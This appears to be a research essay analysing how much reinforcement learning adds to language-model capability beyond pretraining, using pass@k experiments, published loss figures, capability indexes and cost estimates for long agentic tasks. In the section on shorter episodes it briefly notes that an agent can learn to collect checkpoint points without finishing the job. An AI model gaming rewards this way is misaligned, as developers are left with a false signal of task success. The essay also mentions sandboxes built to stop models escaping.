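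The example also shows that pass@k can credit a response that contains errors. In the last approach, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors of 100 cancel, so the final answer is right, and Yue and colleagues count the response as correct.

If a model already has the habits, RL may mainly teach it when to use them. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested this with arithmetic puzzles in an unfamiliar notation. Some puzzles give the starting number and ask for the result, which is easiest to find by working forward. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backward. Copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture all reached about 80% accuracy.

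During RL on longer puzzles, the forward-only model then levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the model that could use both methods exceeded 95%. It had learned to match the method to the puzzle. Forward reasoning became proportionally more common when the training set contained more forward puzzles. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that backtracking may likewise spread during RL because it suits the problems developers train on.

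They saw no new method emerge, even though the forward-only model would have benefited greatly from discovering the backward one. This seems to contradict the grammar experiments, but the RL runs may have been too short for anything new to appear. They lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps, while merged steps in the grammar took thousands of iterations to spread, though the two units aren't strictly comparable. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence that RL can build something new late in training. It identifies 13 internal features whose association with reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in RL and significant by the end, though an early association could have been too weak to detect.

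### Getting past a zero success rate

Ordinary RL gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, so it can't start on a problem the model never solves. A very low success rate is almost as bad, because at 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts include a success. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) estimates that stable training at that rate may take 10,000 or more attempts per problem.

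Their remedy is to show the model worked solutions before RL. They chose a problem from AIME 2025 that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in 4,096 attempts, and fine-tuned the model on 50 correct solutions by a stronger model. Its success rate rose to 1.3%, or about seven successes in a group of 512 attempts, and 50 steps of RL then raised it to 80%. To check for memorisation, they changed the numbers to make eight new versions of the problem. The model could already solve some of these occasionally, and its success rate on them passed 80% after further RL.

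They then used the method to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model on thousands of combinatorics and probability problems. On problems of that kind from the MATH-500 benchmark, the original model scored 24.7%. RL without the worked solutions gave 20.8%, and the worked solutions without RL gave 23.2%. Together they gave 40.7%. The gain can't be attributed to either ingredient alone, and the same difficulty arises in dividing gains between pretraining and RL. The benefit was narrow, since the model trained with both did no better on general reasoning puzzles than models trained by ordinary RL.

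*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on five larger models. Each of three rounds took about 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions and then ran RL. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RL. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. The total number of unsolved cases fell by only 188, so about 38 cases that the base models had solved must have become unsolved.

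Some of their starting scores are suspiciously low. One model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0% on AIME 2024 at pass@1 and 15% on MATH-500. The test may have cut off its answers or parsed them incorrectly, in which case part of the later gain would come from shorter or better-formatted answers.

Easier tasks can partly replace a teacher. In the grammar experiments, 60% of the RL problems fitted within the token limit, so the model earned rewards from the start and could apply what it learned to the harder ones. Cai and colleagues also warn against training only on problems the model can't yet solve, and they keep some easier ones when too many attempts would otherwise fail. A developer without a stronger teacher model can include easier problems or pay experts to write solutions.

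### What small experiments can show about frontier training

The largest of these models has about 30 billion parameters, and the RL runs are short by frontier standards. In the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, the model made about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of the 5.3 million in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, and went through the same 2,000 problems nearly 30 times. Anthropic, by contrast, trains in thousands of different RL environments.

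The positive results are safer to extrapolate to larger models than the negative ones. If RL can assemble a new procedure in a model with 4 billion parameters, the method doesn't rule out new procedures, and a stronger base model has more skills to combine. Failure to find a new strategy in a few hundred steps is weak evidence about a run with far more compute and more varied tasks. Compute alone may not be enough, though, because in the run by Yue and colleagues, more steps on the same problems made pass@256 worse. They suggest that larger-scale RL and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limits they found.

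None of the experiments shows how much of a frontier model's ability RL created. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models behind their leading systems, so outsiders can't give the base models 256 attempts at a problem and compare them with the released systems.

### When the selected attempt is one in a million

A language model gives every token some probability, so in principle it can produce any solution with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a correct argument. Whether an ability is "already in the base model" therefore depends on how many attempts the model gets.

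If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, a solution takes about 10 billion tokens, which costs $10,000 at a dollar per million tokens. Someone must also recognise the one correct attempt among a million. If RL makes the model succeed half the time, a solution costs about two cents, and for many purposes nobody needs to check a million candidates, so it makes sense to say the model has gained a capability in practice.

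On long tasks, it is hard to distinguish selecting existing abilities from adding new ones. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake is fatal, a base model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is under 1%. If RL raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, the model succeeds 37% of the time. This looks like a new ability when measured by pass@256, even though RL only made the model more likely to take steps it already usually got right.

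A solution that the model finds only once in a million attempts is too rare for RL to learn from directly. Training has to raise the odds in stages, through easier tasks or by improving separate steps, and each stage changes which attempts the model makes next.

A plan of this kind counts almost entirely as RL's contribution when we estimate how much planning was selected by outcomes, because the model would hardly ever have followed it if its attempts hadn't been scored. This makes imitation less reassuring, since hardly anyone would have put the whole plan together, even if each step is one a person might take.

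## Released models: comparing pretraining loss with capability scores

Outsiders now know how well many of the base models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading systems predict text, though they can't run those models. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December. RL comes after pretraining, so it can't change this number. If two models have the same pretraining loss and one does much better on benchmarks, something other than better text prediction must explain the difference.

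### Two sets of figures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes most techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of data. On that view, pretraining loss is the central measure of progress. OpenAI computes it on source code from inside the company, as Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, explains. OpenAI's researchers had spoken about this test before. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on one of their discussions, quotes them calling the code a very good held-out set because they know it isn't public, and joking that a model is its "monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single repository that holds all of a company's code.)

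According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had about 0.76. A loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct next token a probability of 37% on average (geometric mean). The average is 40% at a loss of 0.91 and 47% at 0.76.

Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for a shared limit on development, partly because it misses what RL adds. He cites a group of models with nearly equal losses but very different capability scores. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists the figures and notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes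 of the two curves but not their levels.

The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version (AECI) of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that each model m has one underlying capability C, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. It then finds the values that best fit all the known results:

score of m on b = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

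To fix the scale, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI has published its own scores for the same models, with uncertainty intervals, so it is possible to check Anthropic's numbers. (Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the usual name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
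| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 (by definition) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | | 133 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | | 140 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

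### 22 points at constant loss

From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while pretraining loss hardly changed. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, which had much more pretraining but no RL on long reasoning, the AECI rose by 10 points. On Epoch's public index, the gains are 18.4 and 8.8 points, so the ratio is a little over two to one on both indexes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits RL with much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3. The ranking of o3 above GPT-4.5 is well supported because their intervals are far apart. The sizes of the gaps are less certain because GPT-4o's interval covers almost 13 points.

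Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Over that period, the ECI of OpenAI's models rose from 125.8 to 152.0.

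It would be wrong to conclude that RL supplies two-thirds of capability because 22 is about two-thirds of 32. The two gains are alternatives that start from the same model, and nobody has added them together:

| | Without RL on long reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | 127 (GPT-4o) | 149 (o3) |
| Loss of 0.876 | 137 (GPT-4.5) | No such model from the same period |

If the gains from a better base and from RL were additive, a reasoning model with GPT-4.5's base would have scored 159. It would have scored higher if a better base makes RL more productive, as it did in the chess experiments, and RL's share of the gain would then depend on whether the base or RL is credited first. Mowshowitz says GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, but GPT-5.5 also had newer RL, so we can't use its score as a substitute for that model's.

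The figures are more useful for judging what a developer gets for its compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it chose to scale up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 150 on the ECI, almost 13 points more than GPT-4.5. Users had noticed GPT-4.5's weakness before GPT-5 existed. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* reports that GPT-4.5's launch video showed the model losing to o3-mini, which cost a fiftieth as much, and that OpenAI announced GPT-4.5's retirement a month and a half later.

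RL's advantage was largest at the start. o1 used about a tenth of o3's RL compute, yet the step from GPT-4o to o1 added 14 points on the ECI, while the step from o1 to o3 added only 4.5. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's convention that each whole number in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was therefore roughly tenfold, and it added 11.4 points. If a tenfold increase in compute adds r = 4.5 points in RL and p = 11.4 points in pretraining, RL's share of training compute in the best mix is r/(p + r), or 28%. Using Anthropic's larger gap of 6.5 points between o1 and o3, the share is 36%.

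These percentages are rough, because GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of improvements in data and methods, and o3 may have had better RL tasks than o1. Still, the percentages agree fairly well with the 25% to 40% implied by the exchange rates Ord and Nesov discussed, and they come from a broad index rather than a single mathematics competition.

### What else differed between the models

The reasoning models in the table used far more tokens per question than the other models. Epoch AI tested o1 and o3 at their high setting and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64,000 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 answer almost immediately. If Ord's comparison of Claude 3.6 and 3.7 at equal numbers of tokens is right, longer reasoning accounts for most of the seven AECI points between them, and RL for only a small part.

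That split describes what users pay for, but a developer that skipped the RL would lose nearly all seven points, because the model would make poor use of the extra tokens. Epoch's scores also suggest that extra tokens soon stop helping a model whose training stays the same. OpenAI's o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more compute on each question, scored 148.7, two points above o3. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points above GPT-5. If o1 followed the same pattern, more inference couldn't have raised its score much, so the later gains probably needed the additional training.

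Other post-training improved over the same months. Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained three AECI points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet at nearly equal loss, before Anthropic had released any reasoning model. Some of that gain may have come from RL on code, and some from better fine-tuning data. The effect could be larger at OpenAI. GPT-4.1, which also doesn't reason at length, came out two days before o3 and scored 137.4 on the ECI, nine points above the original GPT-4o and about halfway to o3. OpenAI may have pretrained GPT-4.1 afresh, so the nine points may not all come from post-training. But GPT-4.1 also matched GPT-4.5 at a small fraction of the price, which makes it doubtful that the 10 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 all came from lower loss. The comparison may therefore overstate the gains from both RL and pretraining by including improvements that came from elsewhere.

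Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal base models either. The test measures how well a model predicts OpenAI's code, and a developer could add a lot of text about mathematics or medicine to the training data without changing the loss much. o3's loss is 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, which could be rounding or could mean that OpenAI trained the base a little further before the RL. Mid-training on text that resembles the RL tasks would raise the final score but change the loss on code very little.

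The index favours the skills that RL trains, because many of the benchmarks that distinguish strong models consist of mathematics, programming and science questions with answers a program can check. A model that improved mainly in breadth of knowledge or quality of prose would gain little on it. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* similarly complains that GPT-4.5's launch dwelt on the model's small improvements instead of its strengths. The spacing of scores also depends on the logistic formula and on which benchmarks Epoch includes, and nobody has shown that the step from 127 to 137 is the same amount of capability as the step from 139 to 149.

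All these problems cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence. o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the AECI, even though its base model was worse by OpenAI's preferred measure. Longer reasoning, better fine-tuning and a favourable choice of benchmarks could each explain part of that difference. But longer reasoning depends on RL, and GPT-4.5 should have had much of the better fine-tuning, since it came out only two months before o3.

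### A test on open models

With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, outsiders can measure the loss themselves. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, collected 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He computed each base model's log-perplexity on text newer than its training data, and then fitted

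ECI = a − b · (log-perplexity) + c · (release date)

The coefficient c, the yearly gain among models whose bases predict text equally well, was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight scores rose 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so this gain was 52% of the total, with an interval from 35% to 75%. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores.

Reading 52% as RL's share overstates RL's contribution in one way and understates it in another. The estimate is too high because c covers everything that improved apart from the base model's predictions, including longer reasoning and fine-tuning on the outputs of stronger models. Open developers in particular have had stronger closed models to learn from. The estimate is too low because the formula has no term for the interaction between pretraining and RL. If a better base model lets RL achieve more,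 part of that gain is counted as the base model's contribution.

All 19 models had already learned to reason at length, so Ivanov's estimate leaves out the large first gain from introducing reasoning, which the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 captures. It measures the later gains and shows that models kept improving at fixed perplexity for at least 18 months. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies reliably to closed models. It could easily differ at a company such as OpenAI, whose pretraining loss stayed flat for years and then fell quickly.

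### The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for the evaluator METR, fitting two connected straight lines to 13 models and leaving out an unreleased one. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for it as roughly four to ten.

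The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and notes that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outsiders estimate that the largest pretraining runs take three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for OpenAI to fix its problems and use the research and computing power it had accumulated. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to be shown to be better, and criticises METR for leaving this one out.

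OpenAI's earlier figures fit this account. By Epoch's dates, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out a year apart, and loss fell by 0.08 between them, about half the 2026 pace. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year. Much of the sevenfold acceleration therefore comes from how little loss fell in the flat years before it.

Loss also stayed flat partly because OpenAI chose not to release larger models. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, every model OpenAI released in the two years after GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4. A smaller model that predicts text as well as a larger one is an advance in pretraining, but it reduces costs instead of loss. It would also have made RL cheaper, since RL requires a model to write enormous numbers of tokens. So better pretraining probably contributed to the capability gains at constant loss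 by making more RL affordable.

Anthropic's pretraining didn't stall, so its results are a rough test of the catch-up account. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that the difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. This fits the catch-up account, but OpenAI catching up can't explain why Anthropic sped up at all. Something else, such as better methods or more computing power, probably helped both companies. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better use of the same compute.

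Ord has suggested that the break may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports this concern, doubts it, although OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. A small set would matter less for comparing models, because every model is tested on the same code and an unusually hard file raises all their losses together. Ord's other objection, as Ivanov describes it, is that recent models have trained more heavily on code, so their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on text in general. Developers do adjust the proportion of code, and Raschka expects that some of pretraining's future gains may come from this choice. Ivanov tested the objection by measuring perplexity separately on code, web text and a mixture of other sources. The three correlated strongly, and his result changed little whichever one he used. This is reassuring about open-weight models, but OpenAI could have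 changed its training mixture more sharply than their developers did.

Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for the new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more of the text and is harder to predict, so a loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.904 × 0.95 = 0.859 on the old scale. A correction of that size is larger than the whole difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and would mean that pretraining improved between GPT-4 and GPT-4o more than the graph shows. It wouldn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, as long as all three used the same tokenizer.

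### Why capability scores did not jump with it

If lower loss makes models more capable, OpenAI's scores should have risen faster in 2026. Techkoll reports that METR found no such acceleration in the ECI or the METR Capability Index.

Each 0.01 drop in loss went with a gain of about 0.9 ECI points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about 3.2 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. At METR's rate, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after February 2026, which would correspond to a gain of 10 points at the lower ratio and 37 at the higher. Ivanov puts Epoch's current frontier trend at 16.6 points a year, or about 12 points in nine months. Even at the lower ratio, better pretraining would account for most of the expected gain and leave little for RL.

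Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation in a short research note that Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they predict text and how effectively they use additional output tokens, and using tokens more effectively can raise benchmark scores while loss stays nearly the same. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Because both indices let models use output tokens freely, scores could appear to rise in one steady line even if token use improved first and loss fell later.

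If METR's hypothesis is right, RL's share of OpenAI's gains fell in 2026, since RL is the main way to teach a model to use long reasoning well, and the overall pace continued because pretraining contributed more. But there are other possible explanations. A drop in code loss may now bring less general capability than it did in 2023, particularly if it reflects more code in the training data. The benchmarks may also be too easy to show the full improvement. In either case, RL could still be contributing as much as before.

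### The acceleration of 2024

Capability scores did speed up two years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch links the change to reasoning models and the growing focus on RL. It also tested how well different curves predicted data they hadn't been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, seemingly because of reasoning models.

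The dates match only loosely, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. A break point fitted to scattered data can easily be off by that much. Epoch AI also warns that its scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, which affects the earlier slope. It has also divided the models by type instead of by date. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

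If all the extra speed is attributed to RL, its share is 7 of 15 points a year (47%) from the first pair of slopes and 8 of 14 (57%) from the second. This assumes that everything else kept improving at the old pace. But the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, so at OpenAI, RL and longer reasoning may have replaced the earlier source of progress as well as adding to it.

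In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the acceleration at the frontier came from OpenAI's models, which sped up enough to overtake the others. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their slope similarly doubled in late 2025.

Epoch's published scores support this. OpenAI's best models improved by about 2 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and by about 20 a year from GPT-4o to o3. Anthropic's improved by about 11.5 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by about 13 a year from there to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. The early rates are imprecise, partly because Epoch's scores for two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart differ by four points, but the difference between the companies is much larger than that.

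The Anthropic figures also show why a break in the trend is a poor measure of RL's contribution. The three Sonnets gained 10 AECI points in eight months at nearly constant loss, so almost all of that gain came from improvements after pretraining. But because Anthropic's overall pace hardly changed, someone looking only for an acceleration would have concluded that RL contributed little.

Forecasts depend partly on what caused Anthropic's later break. Many people attribute it to coding agents that help Anthropic's researchers build the next models. nostalgebraist suggests it could instead be the same speed-up from large-scale RL on reasoning that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving later. If each company's slope doubles once when it scales up this kind of RL, the frontier's slope doesn't double again when a second company catches up. In nostalgebraist's account, the trend lines before and after each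 break are roughly straight. That would mean RL lastingly increased the rate of progress, rather than causing a single jump after which the old rate resumed.

Pretraining may also explain part of it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores in several ways and suspects a substantial jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, followed by a moderate acceleration. If the jump came with a larger base model, much of it would be due to pretraining. dprkay accepts that METR's analysis rules out a jump alone, but finds that the data also fit a jump followed by a slope about 1.6 times the earlier one. A jump with Mythos can't explain a break that was already visible in late 2025, before Mythos, but it could explain some of the speed of improvement since then, when Anthropic's pretraining loss also seems to have fallen faster.

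## Long agentic tasks: costs, environments and results

Many of the benchmarks behind the capability indexes consist of separate questions, but developers increasingly want models to do agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools, observes the results and decides what to do next, sometimes for hours. These tasks are the hardest case for outcome-based RL because each episode is expensive, the reward arrives only at the end, and training has to divide the credit among hundreds of actions. Unless developers can get around these problems, models may continue to learn long plans mainly by imitation, even where outcome-based RL shapes their short ones.

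### The price of a million-token episode

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord uses METR's tests of o3 as an example. METR let the model use about 16 million input and output tokens per task, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 1.5 hours. Ord guesses that about a million of the tokens were output, so a pass or a fail would supply at most one bit for every million tokens the model writes. He also cites the writer Steve Newman's point that, for projects that last a month, learning one bit per month is a slow way to make progress.

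An episode's result probably carries less than one bit on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A result carries a full bit only if the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at that particular task. On a training set like this one, every attempt would get the same score on two-thirds of the tasks, which gives GRPO no learning signal, and the average would be at most a third of a bit per episode. METR runs each task only six times, so more attempts would reveal some variation, but little on tasks where success is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

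A run with 10,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each and a million output tokens per attempt would produce 160 billion output tokens over 160,000 attempts. The outcomes would provide at most 160,000 bits of information. If R1-Zero's attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, it handled about 53 billion tokens in 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 160 billion tokens would take about 300,000 GPU-hours. The estimate of elapsed time assumes that the model writes 50 tokens a second, that each update uses 32 tasks, and that each update waits for all its attempts to finish. The run then needs 313 updates, one after another.

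| Output tokens per episode | Total output tokens | GPU-hours | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6 billion | 3,000 | 17 hours |
| 100,000 | 16 billion | 30,000 | 7 days |
| 1 million | 160 billion | 300,000 | 72 days |
| 10 million | 1.6 trillion | 3 million | 2 years |

Real runs would need more GPU-hours, because generation slows as the context grows, tools take time to respond, and a frontier model may be larger than DeepSeek's. Still, a company with a million H100s could supply 300,000 GPU-hours in under 20 minutes. The 72 days are harder to reduce. More chips let a developer run more attempts in parallel, but they do little to speed up a single attempt, and the model has to learn from one round before it can do better in the next. Putting 320 tasks into each update would cut the number of updates to a tenth and shorten the run to about a week. For a frontier company, the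 time that long tasks take may therefore limit RL well before compute does.

### Which actions earned the reward

GRPO relies on repetition to separate useful actions from useless ones, and how much repetition it needs depends on how much difference an action makes. Suppose a model succeeds about half the time, and some choice raises its success rate by d. If we compare n attempts that made the choice with n that didn't, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n). For the effect to be twice the standard error, we need

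n = 2/d²

Detecting that a choice raises the success rate by 10 percentage points takes 200 attempts with that choice and 200 without it. Detecting a one-point gain takes 20,000 of each, or 40 billion tokens in total if each attempt uses a million. The same attempts also provide evidence about every other choice, so the number of tokens needed doesn't multiply with the number of choices. But most single decisions in a long task matter only slightly, so the rewards provide very little evidence about them.

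Habits that recur throughout an attempt are much easier to learn than a choice the model makes once per attempt, because a small improvement at each step has a large combined effect on the outcome. For example, if reading error messages more carefully raises the reliability of each of 100 steps from 99.3% to 99.5%, the success rate for the whole task rises from 50% to 61%. RL on long tasks should therefore teach general working habits well before it teaches the model to choose a slightly better overall plan.

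One remedy is a critic, a second model that estimates at every point how likely the attempt is to succeed. The credit for an action is then the change in that estimate:

credit = V(after the action) − V(before it)

If finding a bug raises the critic's estimate of the chance of success from 40% to 70%, the search gets a credit of 0.30, and a detour that leaves the estimate at 70% gets none. Over a whole attempt, the credits add up to the final reward minus the first estimate. The SemiAnalysis report *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) explains that GRPO became popular with open developers because it saves memory by not using a critic. Patel and AJ expected the large companies to keep using versions of PPO, an older algorithm that uses one. But the critic has to learn from outcomes, and its estimates are likely to be least reliable for unusual plans, where a developer would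 most like to know whether the model has found something new.

### Training that doesn't wait

The slowest attempts hold up training. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most large-scale RL on language models collects a full batch of attempts before updating the model, which leaves chips idle. *PEARL* (2026) reports that when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on software bugs from SWE-bench, generating the attempts took 81.8% of the total time, even with four times as many GPUs as the training stage had. If training took the rest, generation used about 95% of the GPU time, excluding time when one stage's GPUs waited for the other. *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025) adds that extra GPUs barely shorten the slowest attempts.

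A developer could start more attempts than it needs and discard the unfinished ones once enough are done. *DORA* (2026) argues that the longest attempts carry the most information because they contain the most intricate reasoning. Discarding them would also bias the model toward quick solutions, because its slow successes would never count in training. Another method pauses unfinished attempts at each update and resumes them with the new version of the model, so several versions contribute to a single attempt.

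Asynchronous training runs generation and learning at the same time on separate chips. Some attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and developers limit how outdated that version can be. *ROLL Flash* found that running both at once raised throughput without making the trained model worse.

GRPO fits this arrangement badly, because it can't score an attempt until the other attempts at the same task finish. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) makes only one attempt per task, so 16 attempts cover 16 different tasks, and each can be used for training as soon as it ends. Without a group of attempts to compare, a pass on a task the model nearly always fails counts the same as a pass on an easy one. Earlier single-attempt methods either used a critic to make up for the missing comparison or trained synchronously. *FlashREINFORCE* claims to be the first to scale to long runs and large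 models without a critic or synchronous training.

Running attempts in groups also wastes compute. *ProRL Agent* (2026) uses an algorithm that discards every task on which all attempts passed or all failed. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, 44% of groups of 16 contain no success, and at a million tokens per attempt, each of those groups wastes 16 million tokens. *ProRL Agent* refills its task queue as soon as it empties, which keeps the chips busy but doesn't recover the wasted work.

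### Making the episodes shorter

Developers can also cut the cost by checking the work along the way. Ten checkpoints in a million-token task can provide up to ten bits of information. Each result covers only a tenth of the actions, so it is easier to tell which actions helped. But an agent can learn to collect points at checkpoints without finishing the job.

Training on shorter tasks first has a similar effect. If a 1.5-hour task consists of three half-hour stages and the model completes each stage 79% of the time, it completes the whole task about half the time. Training on the stages separately yields 0.74 bits per stage, or 2.2 bits for the same number of tokens as one full episode. Raising the success rate on each stage to 90% would raise it to 73% on the whole task, without running any full-length episodes.

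This works only if the task divides into stages. METR deliberately leaves out tasks that people could easily split up. It pictures a long task as something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only given the earlier attempts. Practice on separate stages would teach little about such tasks beyond the component skills.

Context management reduces the amount a model has to read. An agent that takes 200 actions, each adding 5,000 tokens, ends with a context of a million tokens. Because it rereads its whole history before every action, it reads about 100 million tokens in total. If it instead writes a short summary every 20 actions and continues from that alone, the total falls to about 10 million. Caching avoids most of the repeated arithmetic, but the chips still have to load the history from memory. Training must also assign credit for writing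 the summary, and a detail the summary omits may not matter until hours later.

Teams of agents mainly save time. Ten agents working in parallel can write 100,000 tokens each in about half an hour, while a single agent would take 5.6 hours to write the same million. But the total number of tokens doesn't change, and training has to divide credit among the agents as well as among their actions.

### Building the environments

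Every task also needs an environment and a way to score the result. Patel and AJ reported in June 2025 that AI companies were recruiting science PhDs, through firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Handshake, to write hard enough problems and the rubrics for grading them. Startups had also begun to build environments. Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one RL stage of Qwen3, but it had to filter them for difficulty, novelty and range. A later stage covered more than 20 domains.

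Long tasks also make the engineering harder. According to Patel and AJ, an environment has to respond quickly, recover from crashes, withstand outside attacks and stop the model from escaping. An agent that trains on the web also runs into captchas and other anti-bot defences, which appear unpredictably and can ruin an attempt after hours of work.

Developers seldom publish what they pay for environments, but labour alone could easily cost more than compute. If an expert paid $100 an hour needs ten hours to write and check one long task and its scoring rule, ten thousand tasks cost $10 million. The 300,000 GPU-hours of training cost $600,000 at $2 an hour. Developers can reuse the tasks for later models until the tasks become too easy. The work is also slow. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them (METR, 2026).

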